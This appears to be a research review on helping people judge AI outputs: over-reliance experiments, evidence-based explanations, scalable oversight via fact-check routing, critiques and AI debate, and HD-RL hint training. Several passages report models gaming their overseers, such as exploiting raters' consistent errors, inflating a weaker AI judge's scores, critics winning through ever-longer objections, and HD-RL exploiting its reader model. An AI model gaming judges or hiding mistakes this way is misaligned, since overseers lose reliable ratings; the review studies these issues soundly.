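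In the main experiment by Le and colleagues, 302 people each judged 12 houses. One group saw the model's answer and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without the answer. A third, the evaluative group, saw the evidence for all three possible prices but no answer. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them.

Participants divided 100 points among the prices to show how likely they thought each one was. The researchers graded these estimates with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the actual outcome. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 80% to an answer scores 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong.

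| | Answer and its evidence | Same evidence, answer hidden | Evidence for every price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |

The evaluative group had the best Brier score, by about a third of a standard deviation, and took no longer than the others. Hiding the answer was enough to reduce agreement with wrong predictions, but people who saw evidence for only one price, without being told which, also rejected many correct predictions. Showing the evidence for every price prevented many of these mistaken rejections.

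The result depends on how often the model was wrong. Compared with people who saw the model's answer, the evaluative group followed its wrong predictions 20.6 percentage points less often but also rejected its right ones 6.6 points more often. If those rates stayed the same with a more accurate model, the gains and losses would be equal when the model was wrong about 24% of the time. The true figure would be higher, because some people who avoid one wrong price will choose the other wrong price. With a model that is right 90% of the time, showing the recommendation would probably lead to more correct choices.

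Le and colleagues asked another 95 people to explain each of their choices. They kept this study separate because having to give reasons is itself a form of cognitive forcing and might have changed the main results. For most houses, people in the evaluative group mentioned the model's evidence more often than people in the other two groups, who relied more on the features of the house and their own knowledge.

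An independent test had a less encouraging result. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. Participants based their estimates on 20 characteristics, such as age, education and part-time work. Those in the evaluative group could press one button to see evidence for a high income and another to see evidence against it.

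| Help provided | Average Brier score | Average time per person judged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.200 | 41 seconds |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 seconds |
| Evidence shown immediately | 0.185 | 56 seconds |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 seconds |
| Evidence behind buttons (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 seconds |

The differences in Brier score were not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that evaluative AI made judgements worse. But its results suggest that a benefit as large as the one in the house experiment is unlikely for this task. Based on the averages and spreads that Kornowicz reports, the 95% interval for the evaluative group runs from roughly 0.01 better to 0.07 worse than people who saw both the recommendation and the evidence.

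Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflicting results:

| | Le and colleagues | Kornowicz |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Options | Three prices | Above or below the median |
| Information about each case | 6 features | 20 characteristics |
| Judgements per person | 12 | 4 |
| Model's accuracy | Right on half the cases | Right on 15 of 20 cases |
| Evidence | Bars, some on screen from the start | Bars and text, hidden until requested |
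| Bonus | £2 for at least 9 right answers | Up to £6, depending on accuracy |

The task probably matters most. With three prices, the display can show that the evidence for two of them is similarly strong, which a single explained recommendation does not. With only two options, evidence for one is evidence against the other, so showing both lists adds little to an ordinary explanation of the model's prediction. The model was also more accurate in the income experiment, so people lost more by not seeing its answer.

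The interface may have contributed too. Only 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative group opened the evidence for every individual. Miller wanted people to be free to choose whether to look at the evidence, but this also let them skip information that was supposed to help. People in this group did not rely entirely on their own thinking either, since they mentioned an average of 1.6 characteristics when describing how they had decided, compared with 3.1 among people who had no help.

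Differences between the participants explain less, because both experiments recruited members of the public online. Miller had in mind consequential decisions that would often require expertise, so neither experiment shows how a doctor would use evidence about several possible diseases. An experiment that varied the number of options and whether people had to request the evidence would show which of these differences matters.

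### Selecting what each person sees

An ordinary feature attribution shows whatever influenced the model, even if it makes no sense to the reader. When a program judges whether a film review is positive, for example, the highlighted words may include "this", "movie" and "is". A selective explanation plays down the parts the reader would probably consider irrelevant.

One research team tested this approach in two experiments with film reviews. The explanations highlighted the ten words that most influenced a model's output. In the first experiment, some of the 118 participants first gave feedback on ten sample reviews, either by writing down the words they considered important or by marking whether they agreed with each highlighted word. A small program used these answers to predict which words each person would find relevant in new reviews, and it turned the other highlights grey. The grey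 words remained visible, so people could still see that they had influenced the model.

Participants then judged 20 reviews, and the model was wrong about half of them. People who had given their views found the AI more helpful and felt they understood it better than people who saw the original highlights. They also found the task more mentally demanding. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how often they agreed with wrong verdicts, though those who had written down their own words did slightly worse.

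The quality of people's input may explain this slight decline. People who wrote down their own words listed only about 11 each, and the most common were all positive, such as "masterpiece" and "amazing". People who responded to the model's highlights identified about 52 relevant words, including negative ones such as "annoying" and "waste". Reacting to an existing explanation was easier than supplying reasons from nothing.

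The second experiment had 161 participants and did not ask them for input. Instead, the program learned from the combined answers of people in the first experiment who had responded to highlights. Some participants saw randomly drawn reviews rather than a fixed set of 20. Among them, selective explanations raised accuracy from 74.6% to 81.8% and reduced agreement with wrong verdicts from 44.4% to 31.5%. These figures imply that agreement with right verdicts rose slightly, from about 94% to 95%, so people did not catch more errors simply by becoming more suspicious.

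This result is more attractive than the trade-off in the forcing experiment, but it comes from a single comparison with about 40 people in each group. With the original 20 reviews, selective explanations again brought no improvement. In the first experiment, most mistakes had occurred on two of those reviews, so the researchers think the fixed set of reviews hid a real benefit. Repeating the experiment with many more reviews would test that interpretation.

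The experiments separate the effects of giving input from the effects of seeing a selective explanation. People felt they understood the model better in both experiments. They found the AI more useful only when they had given their own input, perhaps because this gave them a sense of control. Accuracy improved only in the second experiment, in which they gave no input.

As Chen and colleagues argued, an explanation computed only from a model contains no separate information about whether the model is right. The selection could improve accuracy because the panel's answers added such information. People know which words express an opinion about a film. When the model was wrong, selection raised the share of prominent highlights that supported the correct answer from 35.9% to 43.5%. The method may not work as well where people wrongly consider some evidence irrelevant, since it would then play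 down that evidence.

### Customised counterfactuals and familiar reasons

Another approach lets people influence which counterfactual explanations they receive. *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* (Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game in which players choose plants to keep an alien healthy. Some players were told how a different choice of plants would have improved the alien's health. These explanations came from one of two methods, both of which took account of the player's input. A control group received no explanations.

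Players whose suggestions came from the team's own method, UFCE, performed better, reported more satisfaction and trust, and relied on the suggestions more than players who used the other method, DiCE. But only 70 of the 101 participants completed the experiment successfully, and 24 of those 70 were in the control group. Both methods allowed customisation, so the results do not isolate its effect.

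The game also differs from most decisions that people have to review. In the game, the model determines whether the alien's health improves, so a player who learns how to get a good result from the model has learned the right answer. Relying more on the model then usually helps. But a bank's model can wrongly reject a reliable borrower, and a counterfactual explanation that describes that model perfectly may still support a bad decision.

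Cau and Spano had 288 people judge eight loan applications without AI, with an AI system's answer alone, or with the answer and an explanation. The explanation was a set of similar examples, a feature attribution, a rule or a counterfactual explanation. Counterfactual explanations improved overall accuracy and feature attributions did not, although people found the counterfactual explanations harder to understand than the others. When the AI was right, counterfactual explanations also increased reliance on it and reduced mental effort. The improvement therefore seems to come more from accepting correct answers than from detecting wrong ones. This is also only one result, and in Haag's pooled comparison counterfactual explanations brought no benefit on average.

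Explanations can also imitate the way people already reason. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake product reviews. The interviewees trusted short, plain reviews that mentioned good and bad points, and distrusted excessive detail, contradictions and repeated urging to buy. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to classify reviews and explain its verdicts using such cues. In one explanation, ChatGPT pointed out that a reviewer had described the same product as a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son.

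The researchers then showed 166 people six reviews, each with one of these written explanations and a set of highlighted words from another program. People strongly preferred the written explanations. On a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to 2 (written explanation much better), the average ratings were 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.22 for trust and 1.20 for help with the decision.

These ratings measure how helpful the explanations seemed. Participants' verdicts were not scored against the truth, and ChatGPT had classified all six reviews correctly, so the experiment could not show whether ChatGPT's explanations would make people accept a mistake. The prompt gives some reason for concern because it asked for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation". In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people judged only about 55% of reviews correctly before seeing any advice. If people's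 usual cues are that unreliable, an explanation built on them can seem sensible without helping anyone identify a fake.

The written explanations may also misdescribe how ChatGPT reached its verdicts, because the cues came from interviews and not from an analysis of the model. Naveed and colleagues did not test this, but they argue that an explanation can help people make sense of a decision without accurately describing the model. That is reasonable when the explanation gives people something to check, such as the two conflicting stories about presents, but less so when it is only that a review feels too polished.

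### What people prefer and what helps them

The designs that reduced over-reliance make it harder to accept an answer without looking at the case. They delay the answer, hide it, or play down highlights that have little to do with the question. They all leave some of the judgement to the evaluator, so they can help only if she knows enough to judge the case and is willing to try.

People do not always prefer the design that helps them most. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, people found the question about changing a step more helpful, but the question about assumptions reduced over-reliance more. Cau and Spano found that the explanations people understood least were the ones that improved accuracy. With film reviews, the selective explanations that improved people's judgements did not make the AI seem more useful, whereas giving input made it seem more useful without improving judgements.

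People can also prefer explanations that help them. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people gave up part of their reward to see a highlighted path, which made wrong answers easier to detect. People seem to value explanations that make checking easier and resist designs that improve their judgement by giving them more work. A developer who relies on satisfaction ratings would therefore tend to reject cognitive forcing even where it prevents serious errors.

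Resistance to the extra effort may depend on the setting. Riva, also quoted in Communications of the ACM, expects professionals in healthcare and law to be more willing to accept it. He says users of consumer products typically abandon systems that demand it, even if the effort would improve their decisions.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos suggest using the strictest forcing designs only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision substantially. Kornowicz cites an experiment in which Ma and colleagues tested a similar approach. Their system always gave an explanation but showed its recommendation only when it was likely to be right, and people followed fewer wrong answers. This approach depends on how well a system can predict its own mistakes, since it would still show evaluators its high-confidence errors as ordinary recommendations.

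## What helps people check the answers of AI systems?

Companies that build chatbots use human ratings to train and evaluate them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on people usually being able to judge an answer faster than they can write a good one. In the OpenAI paper *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) expect this advantage to run out, because even experienced specialists will eventually be unable to judge better models' answers reliably.

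An occasional careless rating does little damage, but if raters consistently make the same mistake, a model can learn to exploit it, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Developers can replace human raters with AI judges or automatic tests, but a model can exploit those too. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems using the verdicts of a weaker AI judge. The judge gave the model's answers higher and higher scores as they became less accurate. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) notes that automatic tests may also accept work that doesn't do what was intended. AI judges still depend on people, too. Jain and colleagues, for example, used human fact-checks both to train Google DeepMind's assistant and to measure its accuracy.

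Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that help people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot judge well alone.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

Jain and colleagues tested such help on 1,918 sentences from replies that Google's chatbot Gemini, then called Bard, had given to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Their fact-checking assistant, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, could also rate sentences itself. It checked each sentence 50 times, and the team discarded attempts that broke the required format. Its rating was the most common verdict among the remaining attempts, and its confidence was the share of those attempts that gave that verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 usable attempts called a sentence accurate, its confidence was 61%.

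The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people working without it. Several people rated each sentence, and their majority vote was right on 80.6%. The AI was more accurate overall, but not on the sentences it was unsure about. The team used the AI's rating when its confidence was above 62% and the human majority vote for the other 280 sentences.

| Who rated | The 280 low-confidence sentences | All 1,918 sentences |
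| --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| Unaided people, by majority vote | 71.3% | 80.6% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | 71.3% | 89.3% |

On the 280 sentences, people got about 30 more right than the AI did, which raised the overall score by 1.6 percentage points. Routing cases this way works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy and people do not find the same cases equally hard. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the measured gain may be slightly too high. But routing with a range of other thresholds also scored higher than the AI alone.

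### Help on the uncertain cases

The team then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about, even though people did better on these than it did. They compared nine forms of help with no help, using groups of about 72 people each. Some groups saw only search results, or search results with quotations the AI had selected as evidence. Others also saw its reasoning, its verdict, its confidence or some combination of these.

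Showing people evidence without a verdict raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. The study's statistical appendix lists unaided accuracy as 67.3%, which fits the breakdown below better, so the gain may have been 6 points rather than 4.

| What people saw | Right when the AI's verdict was right | Right when the AI's verdict was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
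| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is an estimate based on the group's overall accuracy of 69.8%. The fuller output helped people most when the AI was right but did the most harm when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Adding the confidence figure did not remove the harm. Evidence alone helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when the AI was wrong.

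The harm from the fuller output is better established than the overall benefit of evidence. The difference between evidence and no help had a *p*-value of 0.023, but the team tested nine forms of help. If none of them worked and the tests were independent, at least one would still differ this much from no help about 19% of the time. Evidence was also not significantly better than most of the other forms, including the fuller output.

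Still, there are good reasons to expect evidence to help. Unlike a verdict, a quotation brings in information from outside the AI. A program checked that every quotation matched the search results word for word, so the AI could choose misleading evidence but could not invent it. The AI may also have found useful evidence but drawn the wrong conclusion from it, in which case hiding the conclusion lets the rater draw a better one. Evaluative AI similarly provides evidence without a recommendation.

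Warnings and money were less effective. Everyone who received the AI's help read a warning that it could be misleading, but people who saw the fuller output still followed wrong verdicts. In a further test, people could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. With this bonus, unaided people's accuracy on the sentences the AI had got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. But people who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict still did much worse on those sentences than unaided people with the same bonus.

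Higher pay reduced over-reliance in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, perhaps because checking a maze carefully was enough to reveal an error. In fact-checking, however, a person can read every quotation carefully and still be unsure of the answer.

### What changed with practice

The team collected more ratings from 264 people who saw search results and evidence, to test how much evidence could improve the combined system. On the 280 sentences, individuals were right 75.1% of the time and their majority vote was right 84.5% of the time. Using these votes for the uncertain cases and the AI for the rest was 91.3% accurate, compared with 89.3% when the votes came from unaided people. The combined system therefore achieved complementary performance on a task where the AI is better than people overall.

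But evidence may not account for the whole improvement. The 89.3% came from the first round of ratings. The 91.3% came from a later round in which people from earlier rounds could take part again, so some had more practice.

A later wave of experiments suggests that practice mattered. Across all 1,918 sentences, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the 280 uncertain sentences, help no longer improved people's ratings, and the fullest output, with the verdict and confidence, lowered individual accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

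| Help for practised people on uncertain cases | Combined accuracy on all sentences |
| --- | --- |
| None | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| All of these and the AI's confidence | 88.9% |

People with practice but no help therefore achieved about half of the 2-point improvement that had seemed to come from evidence. This comparison is rough because the number of votes per sentence differed between waves. Some of the unaided people may also have used the assistant in an earlier wave and learned how to search from it.

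The fullest output probably became harmful partly because practised people had more accuracy to lose by following it. On the uncertain sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time on their own, while someone who always accepted the AI's verdict would be right 60.5% of the time. A company that tests a form of help on new raters should therefore test it again once they have experience.

### Written critiques

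In earlier work at OpenAI, a model pointed out possible flaws in an answer and a person decided whether they were real. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models similar to GPT-3 to criticise summaries of short stories and articles. People looking for flaws saw up to eight of the model's criticisms and could use, edit or ignore them. With this help they reported about 50% more flaws.

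People might accept false criticisms, so more criticisms are not necessarily better. The researchers therefore asked some people to write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to detect. Others found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the criticisms made with help valid, and 73% of those made without it, so the extra criticisms were about as reliable as the rest.

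OpenAI later applied the idea to code. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the team used the rankings to train CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that writes critiques. Planting the bugs made the critiques easier to judge, because the contractors knew of at least one real problem that a good critique should mention.

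CriticGPT found many more of the planted bugs than contractors did, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. It also reported more nonexistent bugs and made more trivial complaints. Longer critiques included more real bugs and more false ones. People who worked with CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than people alone and included fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT alone, but they did not find more of the real problems than CriticGPT alone.

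The team also used CriticGPT to recheck ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a human rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a second person read its critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. Some of the difference may arise because CriticGPT had already selected the cases with critiques, but the result suggests that raters miss many serious faults when they work without critiques.

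Neither study tested whether better ratings lead to a better chatbot. McAleese and colleagues assumed they would, but noted that critics might introduce consistent errors of their own, which training could reinforce.

### Two AI systems that argue

A critic can be wrong, and a person who cannot judge the answer may be unable to judge the criticism either. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers while a less capable judge, such as a person, decides which is right. Each system is rewarded for winning, which encourages it to expose mistakes that the judge would miss. They hoped that refuting a false argument would be easier than defending one. The judge gains little if false arguments are as convincing as true ones.

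In early tests, reading arguments for competing answers did not help people choose the right one. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people write arguments for a right and a wrong answer to questions about long texts, then showed the arguments to judges who had not read the full texts. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round of counter-arguments, and people still did about as well with arguments as without them.

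Two later studies had better results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. These participants judged factual claims about the disease after either a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or a conversation with a single GPT-4o adviser that argued for a randomly assigned answer. The systems could cite sources, and the participants could ask them questions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known developments in science and technology. Their human experiments involved 507 people across several set-ups.

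| Experiment | Help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The 16-point rise in the newer experiment overstates how much the debate helped. Participants began below the 50% expected from guessing, so even people who simply guessed again after the debate would have improved on average. In another version, people answered a related question after the debate and scored 58.4%, which was not reliably above chance.

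The comparison with a single adviser also gives debate an advantage. In both experiments, the adviser argued for the right answer only half the time, so someone who always believed it would score 50%. A real AI system chooses which answer to give and may be right far more often. Even if debate leads people to more correct answers than this kind of adviser does, it may not lead them to more than they would get by simply accepting a good system's answer.

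### Why debate failed in the DeepMind test

Jain and colleagues tested nine forms of help, one of which was to show people two fact-checks of the same sentence, one concluding that it was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. They were right 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than people without help, though the difference could be due to chance. The opposing fact-checks did not mislead people when the AI's main verdict was wrong, but they also did not help when it was right.

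The test used a weak version of debate. The researchers had not trained the assistant to argue for a given side, and took the two fact-checks from its ordinary attempts. Neither fact-check responded to the other, so nobody pointed out flaws in the opposing case. The display also contained twice as much text as the next longest form of help, and the researchers suspect people may have ignored it. By contrast, Carro and colleagues used three rounds and asked debaters to limit each contribution to 100 words.

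People in the DeepMind test could also search the web, so the assistant had little information they could not find themselves. Carro and colleagues report that earlier debate experiments worked better when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. Their own experiment did not hide a text, but it covered subjects most participants knew little about.

Length can cause problems in training as well. In the maths experiment by Kenton and colleagues, one model both solved problems and criticised the solutions, and a weaker AI judge decided between the two roles. Adding the critic stopped the model from exploiting the judge. Its best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained on the true answers. But in early trials without a word limit, the critic learned to write longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Human judges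 might respond differently, but training on their verdicts would still reward arguments for winning, whether or not they were true.

### When people already know the AI's answer

People who rate an AI system's answer usually see it before they look for evidence. They may then give too much weight to evidence that supports it, a tendency known as confirmation bias. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested two ways to help these raters. The two-choice questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and the grammar and vocabulary of Lojban, an invented language. The AI answered 75% of them correctly, and participants knew it was usually, but not always, right.

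In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions before and after talking to a chatbot. Before the conversation, half of them also read an argument by GPT-4 for each answer, as in a one-round debate. The chatbot is GPT-3.5 in the description of the method, but the introduction to the study refers to GPT-4.

Conversation raised people's accuracy from about 55% to 71%, still below the AI's own 75%. People who had read both arguments reached 73% and the others 69%, but the two groups did not reliably differ in how much they improved. The arguments did seem to help on questions the AI had got wrong, though the researchers had not planned this comparison.

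People gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 conversations where the AI had originally been wrong. In 20 of those 72, the chatbot supported the right answer this time. In another 40, people caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. The researchers warn that this strategy may fail with a model that makes consistent mistakes or deliberately hides them.

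In the second study, people had much more time and could use the web. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For every question, they gave an initial estimate, read GPT-4's answer and its reasons, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of the freelancers also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a Lojban translation, for example, one question was whether a word meant "cry" or "scream".

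The lists of research questions did not help. People who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people who did not. In the first wave, the lists reduced accuracy slightly, from 74% to 72%. In the second wave, when people could earn $15 for each right answer and had slightly different instructions, there was no clear difference. Experts thought that only about 40% of the questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so better questions might have worked.

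More worryingly, after searching the web, people in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. The researchers think that finding support for any part of the answer made people more confident in all of it. In the Lojban example, a person might confirm the translation of "at the funeral" and feel reassured, even though both possible answers translated that phrase identically.

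Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, but the study did not isolate it. Websites may also have been misleading or hard for non-experts to understand on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong. A fairer test would have randomly assigned some people to research the same questions without seeing an AI answer. The researchers recruited ten people to work without AI, separately from the main experiment. These ten averaged 73%, about the same as the people who saw GPT-4's answers, and the best two scored higher than all 106 people in the main study. But two others scored 50% and 58%, and ten people are too few to show whether seeing GPT-4's answers made research less effective.

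Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to a model did better than people or the model alone. On factual questions, longer conversations were associated with lower accuracy. The researchers suggest that people did well partly by answering when they already knew the answer and accepting the model's answer when they did not. This is a sensible way to combine two sources of knowledge, much like confidence-based routing, but it doesn't require people to recognise the model's mistakes. The advantage will shrink as models become able to answer more of the questions that people can.

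### Would the results hold for stronger systems?

Most of these experiments used models that were much weaker than the best systems of late 2026. The DeepMind rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, Recchia and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and CriticGPT belonged to the GPT-4 family. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5, which is much newer, but stronger models had appeared by the time they published.

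The gain from routing the AI rater's uncertain sentences to people is the result most likely to change. Suppose a better AI rater were right on 80% of the 280 uncertain sentences instead of 60.5%, while unaided people still voted correctly on 71.3%. Sending those sentences to people would then lose about 24 right answers instead of gaining 30. People given evidence, whose votes were right 84.5% of the time, would still add about 13. A stronger AI would also be unsure about different sentences, so a company would have to test again whether and where people do better.

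The harm from showing a verdict with its reasons is more likely to persist, because it depends partly on how people respond to a convincing case. Better models can write more persuasive explanations, and their remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. People's overall accuracy could still rise even if they catch fewer of these mistakes, because the AI they follow would be right more often. But a rater who always accepts the AI's verdict provides no independent check on it, and training on such ratings would reinforce the AI's existing mistakes.

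As AI systems get stronger, quoted evidence should remain useful for questions that a reliable source can settle. Stronger systems may be better at finding that evidence, but they may also be better at choosing accurate quotations that give a false impression. A long piece of software or an original research argument may have no outside source to quote, so people would need critiques, tests or debate to check it. Those methods would have to work on problems that people cannot solve themselves, but most experiments so far have used short texts, small programs or questions with two possible answers.

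## Can explanations be trained to guide people to better judgements?

In the designs described so far, researchers chose a format by hand, such as a delay or a list of evidence, and then tested it on people. A language model can write many explanations of the same case, so developers can instead train it to write the kind that leads readers to the right answer. Training needs a score for every explanation, but the usual scores do not measure whether readers reach the right answer. Rewarding a model when its own answer is right leaves out the reader. Rewarding explanations that people like can favour ones that are merely convincing, as happened when Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval.

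Shu and colleagues scored each explanation by how accurately people would probably judge the case after reading it. They tested this method, HD-RL, mainly on telling whether a person or an AI system wrote a short social-media post.

### How HD-RL works

The method has five steps:

1. **Collect cases with known answers.** The team took 2,260 Reddit posts from before the release of ChatGPT. GPT-5.4 summarised each post and wrote a new one of similar length from the summary, which gave 4,520 texts.
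2. **Write hints.** Three language models wrote two to six short hints for each text. Every hint had to begin "Look for", and none could state a verdict. The team kept the two least similar sets for each text.
3. **Record people's decisions.** Volunteers read a text with one set of hints and chose "human" or "AI". In total, 2,452 people made 21,263 decisions about 2,712 texts.
4. **Train a model of the reader.** This model takes a text and its hints and predicts how likely people are to choose each answer.
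5. **Train the model that writes hints.** Qwen 3.6, an open-weight language model, writes eight sets of hints for a new text. The reader model scores each set, and reinforcement learning makes the better-scoring kinds more likely.

The team left out verdicts because people might anchor on them, and kept the hints short so that readers would not tire and skip them. The hints from step 2 helped little. People who saw them were right 51.3% of the time (61.2% on human-written texts and 41.2% on AI-written ones).

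The reader model's predictions were useful but imprecise. Log loss averages −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the answer a person actually chose. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.69. The reader model scored 0.57 and a version that saw only the texts scored 0.67, so the hints seem to have influenced people's answers more predictably than the texts did. When the team compared two sets of hints for the same text, the reader model picked the more helpful set 64.1% of the time, counting ties as half right. Only about four people judged each combination of text and hints, so some of the model's apparent mistakes may be due to chance.

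### The objective and the reward

Let *q*(*x*, *e*, *y*) be the predicted probability that someone who sees text *x* and hints *e* will choose the correct answer *y*. The reward is its natural logarithm, ln *q*. Training looks for a way of writing hints that maximises the average of

ln *q*(*x*, *e*, *y*) − *β* × drift − *γ* × length(*e*)

Drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's writing has moved from the original model's. Penalising drift discourages strange text that happens to score well. Length is the number of tokens in the hints. The team set *β* to 0.04 and *γ* to 0.001.

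If the reader model predicts that people will be right half the time with one set of hints and 80% of the time with another, the rewards are:

- ln 0.5 = −0.693
- ln 0.8 = −0.223

The second set scores 0.470 higher. Each extra token subtracts 0.001, so if drift is equal, the second set has the higher total unless it is at least 470 tokens longer.

The logarithm puts extra weight on avoiding badly misleading hints. Raising predicted accuracy from 0.2 to 0.5 adds 0.916 to the reward, almost twice as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.8. The reward can therefore favour consistency over average accuracy. Hints that give 65% predicted accuracy on every text score −0.431, while hints that give 95% on half the texts and 40% on the rest score −0.484, even though people would be right more often (67.5%). Shu and colleagues have not yet compared this reward with one based directly on predicted accuracy.

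### The randomised test

The team tested the trained model on 678 new texts. They randomly assigned 1,277 people to seven groups, who made 14,789 judgements. One group saw no hints, and the others saw hints from versions of Qwen 3.6 that differed in their training or instructions. These estimates adjust for differences between participants and between texts:

| Hints | All texts | Human-written | AI-written |
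| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50.2% | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| Untrained model | 51.2% | 59.9% | 42.4% |
| Untrained model with examples of good and bad hints | 53.1% | 63.3% | 42.6% |
| Model trained on human preferences | 54.0% | 62.9% | 44.9% |
| Model trained to answer correctly itself | 54.7% | 61.1% | 48.2% |
| Model trained on a language model's decisions | 55.2% | 61.9% | 48.3% |
| HD-RL | 63.8% | 66.7% | 60.8% |

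HD-RL beat the next-best method by 8.6 points, and the two 95% intervals (62.2% to 65.3%, and 53.5% to 56.8%) are far apart. Most of the improvement came from AI-written texts, on which none of the other methods got people above 50%.

The preference-trained model had learned what people like, since they preferred its hints to the original ones 62.2% of the time in a separate comparison. But they were right only 54.0% of the time when using them. The training data help explain this. For AI-written texts, people often had to choose between a hint that suggested AI authorship and one that suggested human authorship. They preferred the correct one only 50.8% of the time, so their preferences contained almost no information about which hint would lead to the right answer.

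The comparison is weaker than a fully randomised trial because the seven conditions did not all run at the same time. The groups ranged from 38 to 350 people. Volunteers could stop whenever they liked, and those without hints judged about 18 texts each on average, compared with 12 for those with HD-RL hints. These differences are unlikely to explain the whole lead, but they could affect its size.

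The reader model also overestimated how accurate people would be with HD-RL, predicting 71.2% when the unadjusted figure was 63.7%. Its prediction was exactly right for the model trained on a language model's decisions and too low for the other two trained models. This suggests that HD-RL partly learned to exploit the reader model's mistakes. Further training against the same reader model might keep raising the predicted accuracy without helping people, unless the team collected new decisions and updated the reader model.

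Shu and colleagues repeated the procedure with short speeches from the US Congress, asking people whether the speaker was a Democrat or a Republican. They trained a new reader model on 11,615 decisions and tested the resulting hints on 300 speeches, collecting 4,787 judgements from 480 people. People were right 50.7% of the time with the speech alone, 51.2% with hints from an untrained model given examples, and 61.7% with HD-RL hints. The method therefore works on more than one task, although this test did not include a model trained on human preferences.

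### Guidance or a hidden verdict?

A hint can imply an answer without stating it, and two hints about the same sentence can imply opposite answers. One AI-written post in the study asks for help building a computer processor for a class and adds, "I'm not looking for someone to do the project for me." The HD-RL hint describes this disclaimer as "carefully balanced", which makes it sound artificial. The preference-trained model's hint presents it as a sign of ethical boundaries "common in genuine student queries", which suggests that a student wrote it.

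To find out how common this was, the team had GPT-5.4 read the explanations without the posts and judge which kind of author they suggested. Words such as "polished" and "structured" counted towards AI, and words such as "typo" and "slang" towards a human. For AI-written texts, 81.4% of the HD-RL explanations suggested an AI author, compared with under 40% for every other method. For human-written texts, all the methods usually suggested a human author. The other methods therefore suggested a human author most of the time for both kinds of text, which is consistent with the finding that they improved people's judgements of human-written texts but not of AI-written ones.

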